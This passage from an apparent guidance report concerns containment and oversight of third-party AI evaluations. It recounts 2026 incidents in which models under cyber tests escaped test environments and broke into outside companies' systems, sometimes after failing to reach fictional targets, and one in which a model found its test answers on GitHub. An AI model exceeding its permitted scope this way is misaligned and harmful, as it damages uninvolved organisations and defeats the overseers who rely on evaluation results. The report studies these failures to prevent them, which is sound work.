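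Woodward's most useful criticism is that Irregular gave no dates, named no people and offered no criteria by which an outsider could judge whether the repairs had worked. A customer reading the account is in much the same position as the US officials who received declarations that an assurance system was "effective". Customers may learn more in private, but each would have to ask.

### What Irregular and its customers changed

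Irregular has disabled the affected scenario and says it has added safeguards. It plans to work with the customer to document the setup, assumptions and settings of each test, and to recheck every scenario, including the names in it, before each run. It is also working on better log monitoring, having people read more of what the models do, and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It wants customers and evaluators to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. A white paper on good practice is to follow.

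CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gave few details of what it had fixed. Most of the items Irregular listed are plans, which a customer should record as open gaps until it has seen evidence of the changes.

One obstacle is the speed of the work. Irregular says customers typically want thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. A check that takes a full day would use a third to a half of that time, and people would soon start skipping it. The developer sets this deadline, so it can allow more time or do the slow checks in advance.

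Anthropic's changes are more specific. By 31 August it had restarted outside cyber tests of unreleased models, so the halt lasted less than six weeks. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
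- Try to break out of the environment before using it, with the model under test doing the probing under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the model can actually complete the task.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed and where the network boundary lies.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

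The third practice matters for containment because models that can't reach their intended target often look for another way to succeed, and may try to reach systems outside the test network. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the model turned to the internet after having trouble reaching the fictional target.

These practices are good requirements for a contract, but a partner's commitment to them is only an attestation. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors but has not said publicly how it checks that a partner verifies the configuration each time. The obvious evidence would be a dated test result for every evaluation.

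OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees on scope with outside testers, decides on requests for internet access, and sets expectations for isolation, monitoring, stopping and notification. A containment plan would cover nearly the same topics, though OpenAI published them as questions to consider, not as finished rules. Google disclosed the least. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's security engineering chief, as saying that the company had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process, but she did not describe them.

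On 16 October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of highly capable AI agents. The agencies recommend limiting network access to a strict list of approved addresses and testing the controls before use. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should start or resume a test only if senior leaders accept the risk. Before restarting after an incident, organisations should confirm that the monitors, logs, address lists and shutdown mechanisms work.

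According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies also defined a near-miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. A test machine with an unintended internet connection seems to fit this definition even if the model never uses the connection. If evaluators reported such cases, customers could learn of an open connection before a model attacked anyone.

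### A configuration record for every run

When a partner discovers a fault, its customers need to know which of their past tests it affected. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that most testing contracts don't give them a way to find out. The columnist proposes that every run leave a dated record of:

- the version of the test environment
- the network access that the environment actually had
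- the list of targets
- the model and the safeguards in use
- whether the run shared its infrastructure with other customers
- where to find the stored evidence

The columnist also proposes two contract rights for customers. The evaluator would have to tell a customer about any serious fault in an environment used for the customer's runs, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The customer could also ask the evaluator to report which of the customer's past runs matched the faulty configuration.

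These are one commentator's proposals, and there is no public evidence yet of how well they work. But Anthropic's searches illustrate the problem they address. The first search missed a whole set of runs that had internet access. The second began with an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, which picked out 9.2 million for closer review. A reliable record of each run's network access would have let Anthropic look up the affected runs directly, though it might still have wanted to search more widely for other kinds of failure.

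Suppose one of the invented AI developer's evaluation partners has done 3,000 runs this year. In September it finds that one version of its environment had an open connection for part of June. If the records show that 140 runs used that version, and each transcript takes 10 minutes to read, the developer needs about 23 hours to review them. Without the records, it would have to read all 3,000, which would take 500 hours.

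The record has to show the measured state of the network, not the intended one. If Irregular had believed its machines were isolated and recorded "no internet access" for every run, its records would have been complete but wrong. The partner should therefore attach to each record the result of a connection test run on the same machine as the model.

The proposal has drawbacks. Evaluators would have to store more data. A badly designed record could also reveal one customer's work to another, but the columnist replies that a customer needs to know only about its own runs. The notification duty could produce a stream of trivial warnings, so the columnist would limit it to serious faults in systems that the customer's tests used. The contract still needs examples of a serious fault, for the same reason that it needs examples of a significant change. An unintended route to the internet should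 be the first example of a serious fault.

### A check before each test

The table presents the lessons of these incidents as a check that a developer can carry out with its partner. The middle column lists measures that a company, government body or commentator has already adopted or proposed. The last column lists inferences from how the tests failed.

| What to check | Taken from a source | Inferred from the incidents |
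|---|---|---|
| Scope | Written targets, permitted actions and network limits, which the prompt repeats as instructions (Anthropic) | Both sides sign the same page for each scenario |
| Isolation | The configuration is verified before every evaluation (Anthropic) | The developer repeats the test itself |
| Fictional targets | Names are checked again before each run (Irregular) | The search includes similar names, and someone other than the scenario's writer does it |
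| The task | The model can complete it in principle (Anthropic) | The model also has a way to give up |
| Live monitoring | A monitor flags a breach of scope to a human and ends the run (Anthropic) | Contact with any unapproved address is enough to trigger it |
| Authority to stop | A shutdown policy covers unintended activity and failed monitors (the US agencies) | Either side can stop the test without asking the other |
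| Notification | Faults found in another customer's test count too (SC Media) | The contract sets deadlines in hours |
| Records | Each run has a configuration record (SC Media) | The partner keeps records and logs for at least a year |

To check that the test environment is isolated, the partner can try to reach a harmless web page from inside it. The developer sets up the page and can see any visit without access to the partner's machines. If the page receives a visit, the environment has a route to the internet and the evaluation doesn't start. The two sides should try several kinds of connection, since one blocked route doesn't prove that the others are closed.

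They should also test any list of approved addresses. In a separate case that ComplexDiscovery describes, the testing firm Frontier Security had blocked most of the web but left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable for software maintenance. The model under test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, found the answers to its test there. No systems were harmed, but the result was useless as a measure of the model's ability. A single approved site can contain millions of pages, so the scope should state what the model may do on each site.

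Having the model try to break out is a stronger test, but it comes after the simple connection test. If the connection test has failed, asking a capable model to look for a way out would create the danger the check is meant to prevent. Anthropic recommends running the breakout test without internet access and ideally inside a second closed environment.

Name checks are easier if the scenario uses web addresses that nobody else can own. Internet standards reserve a few endings, such as ".test" and ".example", for such uses, but a model that sees them may realise that the company is fictional and behave differently. The developer or its partner could instead register the fictional company's domain, so that a model that escaped the test environment would reach a page one of them controls. Neither method protects unrelated companies that a model finds by searching, as happened in two of Google's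 three cases.

In Anthropic's January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, which suggests that a model needs a way to give up. A command that ends the run and alerts a human would be easy to add. It would also produce useful evidence, because a model that gives up early may have found a fault in the test.

Notification times in the 2026 incidents leave room for improvement. Irregular took two days to warn OpenAI after Anthropic contacted Irregular. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to contact the affected organisations after identifying the incidents. The UK institute told OpenAI six days after detecting the activity. A reasonable contract might require the partner to phone the developer within an hour of stopping a run, tell affected outsiders within a day, and warn other customers who used the same environment within two days.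 An early call will sometimes be wrong, but the recipient can wait for more facts before acting, while an affected company that hears nothing won't know to take even simple precautions such as changing its passwords.

Keeping logs of routine tests for a year is reasonable because incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic found its January incident in August, about seven months later, and a partner that deleted its logs after 90 days could not have helped to reconstruct it.

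Some tests need the internet, and banning it completely would make them less realistic. Anthropic allows exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope. In such tests, the developer has to replace the alarm on all outside contact with a list of permitted sites and actions, and a person who understands the test has to watch more closely. The developer should approve internet access for only one scenario at a time, so that a partner can't carry the approval over to the next by copying the settings.

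The check would also help the hypothetical AI developer with the partner that rents its test machines. The developer can't find out how the machines' owner manages the firewall, but a connection test shows whether the firewall works. The owner could change the firewall an hour later, so the test has to come just before the run, and the alarm has to stay on throughout the run.

If the developer's two evaluation partners each run 10 rounds of tests a year, and the check takes half a day per round, the checks would take 10 working days a year. Slower work, such as trying to break out of the environment and agreeing on the scope of each scenario, would add five days per partner, bringing the total to 20. The team has 114 days left after its change reports and its quarterly reviews of Class 1 plans, so it has time for this.

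## Using independent assessors and checking their independence

The connection test shows whether one set of machines can reach the internet on one morning. It is harder to judge whether the evaluation partner's whole containment plan is sound, and the invented AI developer's three staff may lack the expertise to do so. They can ask an outside assessor, but then they have to check the assessor's independence, because an assessor who depends on the organisation under assessment may judge it too leniently.

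### When to bring in an outsider

An outside assessment is most useful for a Class 1 plan when the lead organisation can't see the work or has nobody who understands it. It is also worth having after a serious incident, when everyone who ran the work has a stake in how the incident is explained. For most Class 3 plans it would cost more than it could save.

Customers have reason to want an independent assessment because they may otherwise have only the developer's word that a model is safe, and many customers can use the same report. A regulator has the best case for requiring an assessment when the people at risk have no contract with anyone involved. For example, the organisations that models broke into during Irregular's tests could not have asked for an assessment, because they didn't know about the tests.

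The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirming a developer's own assessment from testing the same thing with independent methods. For a containment plan, an assessor could confirm the partner's work by reading its past connection tests and deciding whether they support the plan's conclusions, or test the plan independently by trying to get out of the environment. Confirmation is cheaper, but it can miss a hazard that the partner never tested for.

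Suppose each assessment takes the developer's team eight days to scope, support and read. The team has 94 days left after its checks on test environments, so three assessments a year would leave 70. At that rate, each of the nine Class 1 plans would be assessed once every three years. The two evaluation partners' containment plans should come first.

### What the assessor needs

Like a contract requirement, the claim being assessed has to be specific enough that an assessor could find it false, for example "no machine in this environment could reach an unapproved address during any run in October".

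OpenAI has taken this approach with Apollo Research, one of four organisations it signed up in November 2026 to assess its work from the inside. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine. Two are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

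A precise claim can leave out the main problem. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a lead organisation would most want to know about a plan. The assessor should therefore be free to report a serious problem outside the agreed claim and to say which questions the claim left out.

Access to records and staff is useful only if the assessor chooses which records to read and whom to interview, because managers are unlikely to put forward the engineer who complains most. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticises OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors and says that staff help assessors find their blind spots. Apollo may hold substantive conversations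 only with employees OpenAI has approved, unless it involves OpenAI first, and none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Time is often an assessor's scarcest resource. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, received four, and reduced the scope of its work. The standard it follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

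The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was also short. Three researchers had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Assessors who run out of time should list what they didn't examine.

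Finally, the assessor needs to be able to publish an unwelcome result. METR (2026) warned at the start of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post because METR had received sensitive information. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI changed anything of substance, and a communications department has no obvious role in protecting technical secrets.

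### Four levels of assurance

An assessor who spent a week with a model and one who spent months inside the company can both call their reports independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | Access and evidence | What the audit can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
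| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems and processes | More confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deception by the company | That the company has not deceived the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

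The access grows with the level and scope of the audit. It can include a model's internals, the training process, the use of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. For very sensitive material, the paper suggests letting only part of the audit team see it, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

The limits of AAL-1 matter most now. An auditor at that level may correctly report that a model refused dangerous requests, but has to rely on the company's statements for much else. Apollo's access to unreleased models and training records seems to go beyond AAL-1, but its narrow scope and restricted interviews probably keep it from the company-wide view of AAL-2.

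Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one no longer holds. A report on a containment plan could lapse after any change that would trigger a review of the plan.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including Apollo and METR, which would gain from more demand for audits. This is a reason to look for other support before accepting the amount of auditing the paper recommends, though the scale is still just as useful for comparing reports.

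### What embedded evaluators ask for and what they get

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. OpenAI published its own principles the same month, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarises them.

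Apollo's terms with OpenAI show what one evaluator was able to obtain. The terms in the table come from thezvi and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, except for the rule on financial interests, which is in Apollo Research's general policy.

| | Forum's letter | OpenAI's principles | Apollo's terms and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI systems, serious incidents and company practices | Safety cases, safeguards, dangerous abilities and critical incidents, tested through agreed claims | Four claims, for specified models and periods |
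| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other outsiders' data | Proportionate, within legal, security and intellectual property limits | Agreed code, data and model versions, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction for listed reasons | Responsible publication that protects confidential information | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
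| Independence | No ownership by AI companies, no other significant business with them, no payment that depends on findings | Expert and independent assessors | Staff with a financial interest in the company step aside |

The forum and OpenAI agree that some secrets need protection, but the forum would give assessors the same access as an employee, with a few exceptions, while OpenAI bases their access on what each assessment needs. OpenAI's approach lets fewer people see sensitive systems. However, it also gives the company under assessment a large say in what counts as necessary, and an assessor may not know which records to request until it has looked around.

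Apollo won some useful protections. OpenAI can't withhold data or demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. A more troubling rule bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against publishing a careless remark as fact, but an employee's remark may be the first sign that people are skipping a safety step. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

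Apollo Research sells evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in what counts as good practice. It has argued that outside assessments of training runs should become standard, and says it intends to carry them out. It called the OpenAI pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. That may be fair, but few suppliers would be more critical of a new customer's terms.

By contrast, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator has strong access but weaker independence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the consulting firm Accenture is to have access like an employee's, but Anthropic funds the work directly and the two companies already have a joint business group. That appears to conflict with the forum's condition on other significant business. A reader should want both access and independence, because an assessor may find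 very little without access and may not report what it finds if it isn't independent.

### When the judge is also a supplier

The invented developer's evaluation partners are suppliers that run dangerous tests on machines the developer must check, but they also assess and report whether the developer's models are safe. If the developer leaves them alone to protect their independence, it may repeat the containment failures of 2026, but if it supervises everything they do, it can influence what they find.

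*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same tension for assessors who work inside a company. The paper lists reasonable security measures, such as company-managed devices, vetting, and logs of what assessors open, but warns that too much control over an assessor's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment.

A contract can deal with this by separating decisions about a test's location and safety from decisions about what the results mean, and the terms below are one way to do it.

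| Matter | The developer controls | The assessor controls |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Required isolation, approved addresses and release of the hold point | Tests and methods within those limits |
| Stopping a run | The power to stop for a breach of containment, with a written reason | Its own power to stop, and what it reports about any stop |
| Team | Security vetting against criteria set in advance | Choice of people who pass |
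| Notes | Where sensitive material may be stored | What the notes contain, and who reads them |
| Report | Corrections of fact, and redactions from a fixed list within 10 working days | Conclusions, and an explanation of what the redactions removed |
| Payment | A fee agreed beforehand | No part of it depends on the result |

Suppose a partner finds that the developer's monitoring misses a kind of attack. In the same week, the developer discovers that the partner's alarm for outside connections has been off. The developer may pause the tests until the alarm works, but it must not delay the report on the monitoring. The partner also has to disclose its own failure, because readers need to know whether it affected the results.

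The weakness is that a developer can call almost anything a security problem. Requiring a written reason helps, as does naming an outside referee in the contract who can settle disputes within two or three days. The staff who check containment should not report to the manager whose model is under test. The security team can keep the access logs and release them only to investigate a suspected breach, so that the manager can't see which files the assessor opened and learn what the assessor suspected.

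The partner may in turn refuse a full inspection of its machines, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to answer them. The connection test avoids this problem because it reveals nothing about the questions. If a deeper inspection is needed, a second assessor could inspect the machines and report only on containment, since the partner shouldn't be the only judge of an environment it runs.

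### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

Several evaluators use the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which includes a checklist on working conditions and conflicts of interest, to show that they are independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the standard was meant for outside evaluations of developers' systems, so a lead organisation would have to adapt it for an assessment of a safety plan.

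In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. His first complaint is about the checklist question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company under evaluation or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or is waiting for a job offer from it, could truthfully answer "no".

He is right about that question. But section 2.4 of the standard, which he also quotes, requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and these surely include a pending job offer. So the fault lies more in the checklist than in the general duty. It still matters, because people tend to answer the questions on the form. One of his examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, in which an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.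 He links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR seems to have volunteered the information.

Bak-Coleman cites the scientific journal PNAS, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A developer could ask evaluators about their interests over the same period and whether they are in talks about a job. Disclosure seems insufficient when an evaluator is negotiating a salary with the company, and that evaluator should leave the team.

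His second criticism is that section 2.2 bars the company under evaluation from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator but doesn't mention the company's competitors. On the wording he quotes, a competitor could control the evaluator without breaching that section, although section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose the competitor's stake. His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. He accepts that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

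The forum's September letter is stricter and says that AI companies in general should not own or govern embedded evaluators. That would rule out control by a competitor, but perhaps not a small investment by one. Copying the letter's wording into AEF-1 would close most of this gap.

The third criticism is that an evaluator may soften its report because it wants to be invited to the next evaluation. METR has acknowledged, in a disclosure that NPR quotes, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR takes no payment from the companies, so refusing money doesn't remove the pressure.

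This is the most serious of the three problems. Better disclosure can't solve it because the developer still decides whom to invite. The September letter goes beyond disclosure and calls for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. But an evaluator with secure funding still can't test an unreleased model without access. A developer could commit in advance to a fixed number of assessments, and publish its reasons if it drops an assessor early.

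The best general defence of the evaluators is that few people have the necessary skills. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. This is a good argument against banning everyone with past ties, but evaluators can still disclose those ties.

### The White House accord and Illinois's SB 315

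In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House that included a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their companies' safety practices. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, so a company can evidently count a narrow assessment towards its commitments.

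The promise covers the companies' own safety practices and doesn't specifically extend to their partners' plans. An auditor could reasonably count checking partners as one of those practices, but a company could also choose a scope that excludes it. The four assessments at OpenAI focus on its models, training, monitoring and internal tests. An evaluation partner could have an open internet connection throughout all four, and the assessors might have no reason to look for it.

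Illinois's SB 315 also concerns outside audits. NPR reported at the time of the accord that no law required third-party evaluations, so a developer should check the measure's legal status and starting dates before planning around it. Whether an audit would cover partners' plans depends on what the measure requires the auditor to examine. An audit of whether a developer follows its published safety framework would include a partner's containment plan only if the framework covered it. A duty to audit all of a developer's safety controls would be broader, but the auditor might still examine only the developer's own machines.

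A developer that is already hiring an auditor can have its Class 1 partners assessed too by naming them in the audit's scope. The auditor will need a right of access to those partners, and their contracts have to include it before the audit begins.

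## Following gaps until they are closed and deciding when to stop work

An auditor who gains access to a Class 1 partner will probably find several problems. Some will be trivial, some will take months to fix, and one or two may justify stopping work the same day. The lead organisation has to sort them and keep following up after others have lost interest.

### Turning a finding into a tracked gap

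A finding becomes a tracked gap when it has its own entry in a corrective action plan, with:

- a severity, based on the worst harm that the gap could allow
- an owner, who is one named person with the authority and money to repair it
- a deadline
- interim protection, meaning whatever keeps people safe until then
- the evidence that will show that the gap is closed
- a check by someone other than the person who closed it

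Interim protection is easy to forget because a deadline makes the problem feel dealt with, but a gap due for repair in March is just as dangerous in February as when it was found. The two sides should also agree at the start on what evidence will show that the gap is closed. Otherwise they may end up accepting an email saying "done" as proof.

Aviation rules set deadlines according to how serious a finding is. Under *21.B.225 Findings and corrective actions; observations*, which covers aircraft manufacturers, the UK Civil Aviation Authority must act immediately on a level 1 finding, the more serious kind. It initially gives a firm no more than three months to correct a level 2 finding. Under the EU rule that the training company Sassofia reproduces in *Addressing EASA Regulatory findings when received by an EASA Third Country Organisation* (2024), the authority raises a level 2 finding to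 level 1 if the firm misses the deadline or fails to submit an acceptable corrective action plan, which gives firms a reason not to delay.

The US Department of Defense sets a time limit on approval instead. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a tiered set of security requirements for contractors, a contractor with open gaps at either of the two upper levels can hold a conditional status for up to 180 days, according to the Federal Register (2025). A second assessment of only the unmet requirements then has to confirm the repairs. The text of the rule on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, shows that a contractor at the highest level has to meet at least 80 percent of the requirements and can't postpone any of seven listed ones. One of the seven is having a cyber incident response team.

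How much effort to spend on finding the causes of gaps is a matter of judgement. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA4821 Issue 5* requires firms that maintain British military aircraft to analyse the root cause of every finding. That makes sense for aircraft, but the invented AI developer would waste time analysing why a plan has no glossary. It could reserve the analysis for serious gaps and minor ones that keep recurring.

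Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reports that FedRAMP is retiring its lists of open weaknesses while broadening its requirements for continuous monitoring. This may suit cloud providers, who find many of their weaknesses with scanners. Other lead organisations still need a list because scanners can't detect gaps such as a subcontractor never having signed an agreement.

### Concerns that reviewers wrote down but nobody tracked

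A gap can also escape tracking because the person who noticed it didn't give it the right label. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Engineering Control Issues at Superfund Sites* (2026), published on 1 December, found this on a large scale. Engineering controls are physical barriers or systems that keep people away from contamination, such as fences and caps over polluted soil. The auditors read 1,284 five-year cleanup site reviews from fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

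The reviews listed 235 official issues with these controls, and the EPA tracked those issues for correction. The reviews also mentioned 1,010 concerns that reviewers had not listed as official issues, so about four out of five recorded problems were missing from the tracking system. Problems with caps and fences were the most common in both groups.

The auditors call the 1,010 concerns "potential issues" and don't claim that each one endangered anybody. Many resembled official issues and could weaken a site's protection if nobody repaired them or they got worse. Some were probably too small to track. But a concern outside the system has no deadline and might get no further attention until the next review five years later.

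The auditors explain that the EPA has no specific criteria for deciding when a concern affects a site's protection and therefore needs tracking, so reviewers had to decide for themselves. On average, reviews of government-owned sites listed about as many official issues as other reviews, but significantly more potential issues. This may be because an agency reviewing its own site has less incentive to create an official duty to repair it, or simply because the reviewers at those sites wrote more detailed reports.

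The inspector general recommended that the EPA review the list of potential issues, correct those that matter, and add specific criteria to its guidance. The auditors had also found that staff couldn't search the text of some reports, so they recommended better file conversion. The EPA agreed to all the recommendations and gave completion dates. The inspector general's office now lists them as "resolved", with the corrective actions still pending. In audit language, "resolved" means that the two sides agree on what to do, but a manager could easily think the work is finished. A plan register should use plainer labels, such as "agreed", "repaired" and "checked".

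The EPA Office of Inspector General found earlier that, under a different cleanup programme, the agency had no national process for tracking or verifying limits on land use at hazardous waste facilities.

Tracking every concern can also cause problems. If the EPA had made all 1,245 concerns official, it would have had more than five times as many to follow, and the most serious ones might have been harder to spot. A lead organisation can let reviewers leave a concern untracked if they write down why and someone else reads the reason. For Class 1 plans, however, any concern about a must-have element should be tracked automatically.

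### A corrective action plan for one evaluation partner

In December 2026 the AI developer writes a corrective action plan with the evaluation partner that rents its test machines. Three of the plan's entries are below.

| | Firewall | Reports of changes | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No document shows who checks the firewall on the rented machines | The partner has no duty to report changes | The plan has no template |
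| Severity | Serious | Serious | Minor |
| Cause | The partner assumed that the machines' owner did it | The contract is older than the plan register | Nobody had asked for one |
| Owner | The partner's head of testing | The developer's purchasing manager | The partner's head of testing |
| Deadline | 8 January 2027 | 29 January 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| Until then | No hacking tests on these machines | Connection test and written confirmation of settings before each round | Nothing extra |
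| Evidence of closure | Agreement with the owner, and a connection test that passes after the owner's next update | Signed amendment, and the first report under it | A completed record for one engineer |
| Checked by | Outside network engineer | The developer's security engineer | Keeper of the register, if the gap is in the sample |

The developer is responsible for the second gap, because only the developer can offer the partner a new contract. A corrective action plan that lists only the partner's failings would leave it out.

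The evidence for the first gap includes a test after the owner's next update because a new agreement doesn't prove that anyone follows it. The gap may therefore stay open for some weeks after the partner has done its part. The partner may find that annoying, so the register could list the repair date and the check date separately.

### Sampling the gaps that partners have closed

Suppose the developer's partners close 12 serious gaps and 200 lesser ones in a year. The team should check all 12 serious closures, which might take 18 days. It can't check all 200 lesser ones, so it picks 30 at random and spends half a day on each.

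If a share *p* of all closures is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no bad ones is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a sample of 30, that chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 9.5 percent. So if all 30 are sound, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 9.5 percent of the closures are bad, which still allows up to 19 bad ones among the 200.

Small samples are much less informative.

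| Closures checked, all sound | Rate of bad closures is below (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean sample if 10% are bad | Chance of a clean sample if 40% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 8% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 4% | Under 0.01% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

A manager who checks five closures may find nothing wrong even if 40 percent of all closures are bad, which is roughly the rate the Hanford contractor found among its own serious issues. At that rate, a check of five would turn up no bad closures about one time in 12.

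These figures hold only if the sample is random, meaning that every closed gap has the same chance of selection. If the partner picks the 30, or the team takes the ones with the tidiest files, the result can't be applied to the rest. The checker must also be able to recognise a bad closure. If the checker notices only two-thirds of them, the limit after 30 clean results is about 14 percent instead of 9.5.

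When there are few closures, the formula gives a limit that is slightly too high. If partners had closed only 60 gaps and the developer checked 30 of them and found no bad closures, the limit would be four bad closures among the 60, or about 7 percent. A pooled sample can also miss one bad partner among 40, so a partner that the developer already distrusts needs its own sample.

If one of the 30 is bad, the limit rises to about 15 percent, and the team should reopen that gap and review the other gaps the same person closed. The two kinds of check take 33 of the team's remaining 70 days, which leaves 37 for keeping the register and for surprises.

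### When a partner will not produce or repair a plan

A partner may ignore the developer's requests or keep promising to deliver a plan next month. The developer needs to decide in advance what it will do if this happens, because people under pressure to meet a launch date will usually find a reason to wait a little longer.

FedRAMP's *ConMon Performance Management* describes the escalating steps that US agencies have used with cloud providers. (Since June 2026, when FedRAMP began moving to its new rules, the document has been reference material only.) An agency first asks the provider to explain a shortcoming and its remedy. If that fails, the agency demands a root cause analysis and a formal corrective action plan. It can then suspend its approval of the service, and finally revoke the approval and move its data elsewhere. The provider gets a chance to object at each step, but the agency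 can skip this for severe problems. The notice to the provider must include what it has to do to return to good standing.

The guidance also suggests triggers for each step. Five or more high-impact weaknesses open for over 30 days lead to the first step, and five or more open for over 60 days lead to the second. Failing to report a change leads straight to the second. Set triggers save officials from arguing over each case, but these have an obvious flaw, since four high-impact weaknesses could stay open for a year without setting off either of the first two triggers. Agencies may choose their own triggers, and for a containment plan one overdue must-have gap should be enough.

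Refusing access can be a trigger too. The UK CAA's *145.B.350 Findings and corrective actions; observations* classes an aircraft maintenance firm's failure to give the regulator access after two written requests as a level 1 finding, the same level as using falsified documents to get or keep a certificate. The AI developer could likewise treat a second unanswered request for a Class 1 plan as a serious gap, without having to prove that the partner's work is dangerous.

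The developer has five ways to respond, and each one needs something in place to be believable.

| Response | What it could mean for an evaluation partner | What makes it credible |
|---|---|---|
| Added protection | The developer watches the model's traffic from its own side and can cut the connection | It needs no consent from the partner |
| Reduced scope | The partner gets only weaker models, or tests that involve no hacking | The developer decides which models it shares |
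| Withheld approval | The developer doesn't release the hold point before the next round | Nobody has promised a launch date that depends on the round |
| Suspension | All tests with the partner stop | The contract allows it, and a named person can order it alone |
| Replacement | Another evaluator takes over the tests | That evaluator has already completed a trial round, and the developer holds the old test records |

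Added protection is often the best immediate response because it reduces the danger while the two sides argue. But it also removes some of the pressure on the partner to produce a plan, so it should have an expiry date.

### Who may stop the work, and who may restart it

The nuclear industry has clear rules on who can stop a contractor. The *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority* clause in Brookhaven National Laboratory's DOE contract lets any DOE employee stop work if the contractor causes substantial harm or presents an imminent danger to people or the environment. Only the contracting officer can stop work for any other reason. This division seems right because a junior employee who sees a danger shouldn't have to find a manager first, while a dispute over paperwork or cost can wait for someone who knows the contract.

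Under *10 C.F.R. § 851.4*, the energy secretary has a stronger power to issue compliance orders, which can require a contractor to stop work and normally take effect immediately. The contractor has 15 days to ask the secretary to cancel or change the order, but asking doesn't by itself suspend it. If it did, a contractor could keep working for as long as it could prolong the appeal.

For its Class 1 plans, the AI developer might adopt these rules:

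- Anyone on either side can stop a run if a machine contacts an unapproved address or someone is in danger.
- The head of safety can suspend all work under a plan if a must-have gap passes its deadline, the partner refuses access twice, or someone finds a falsified record.
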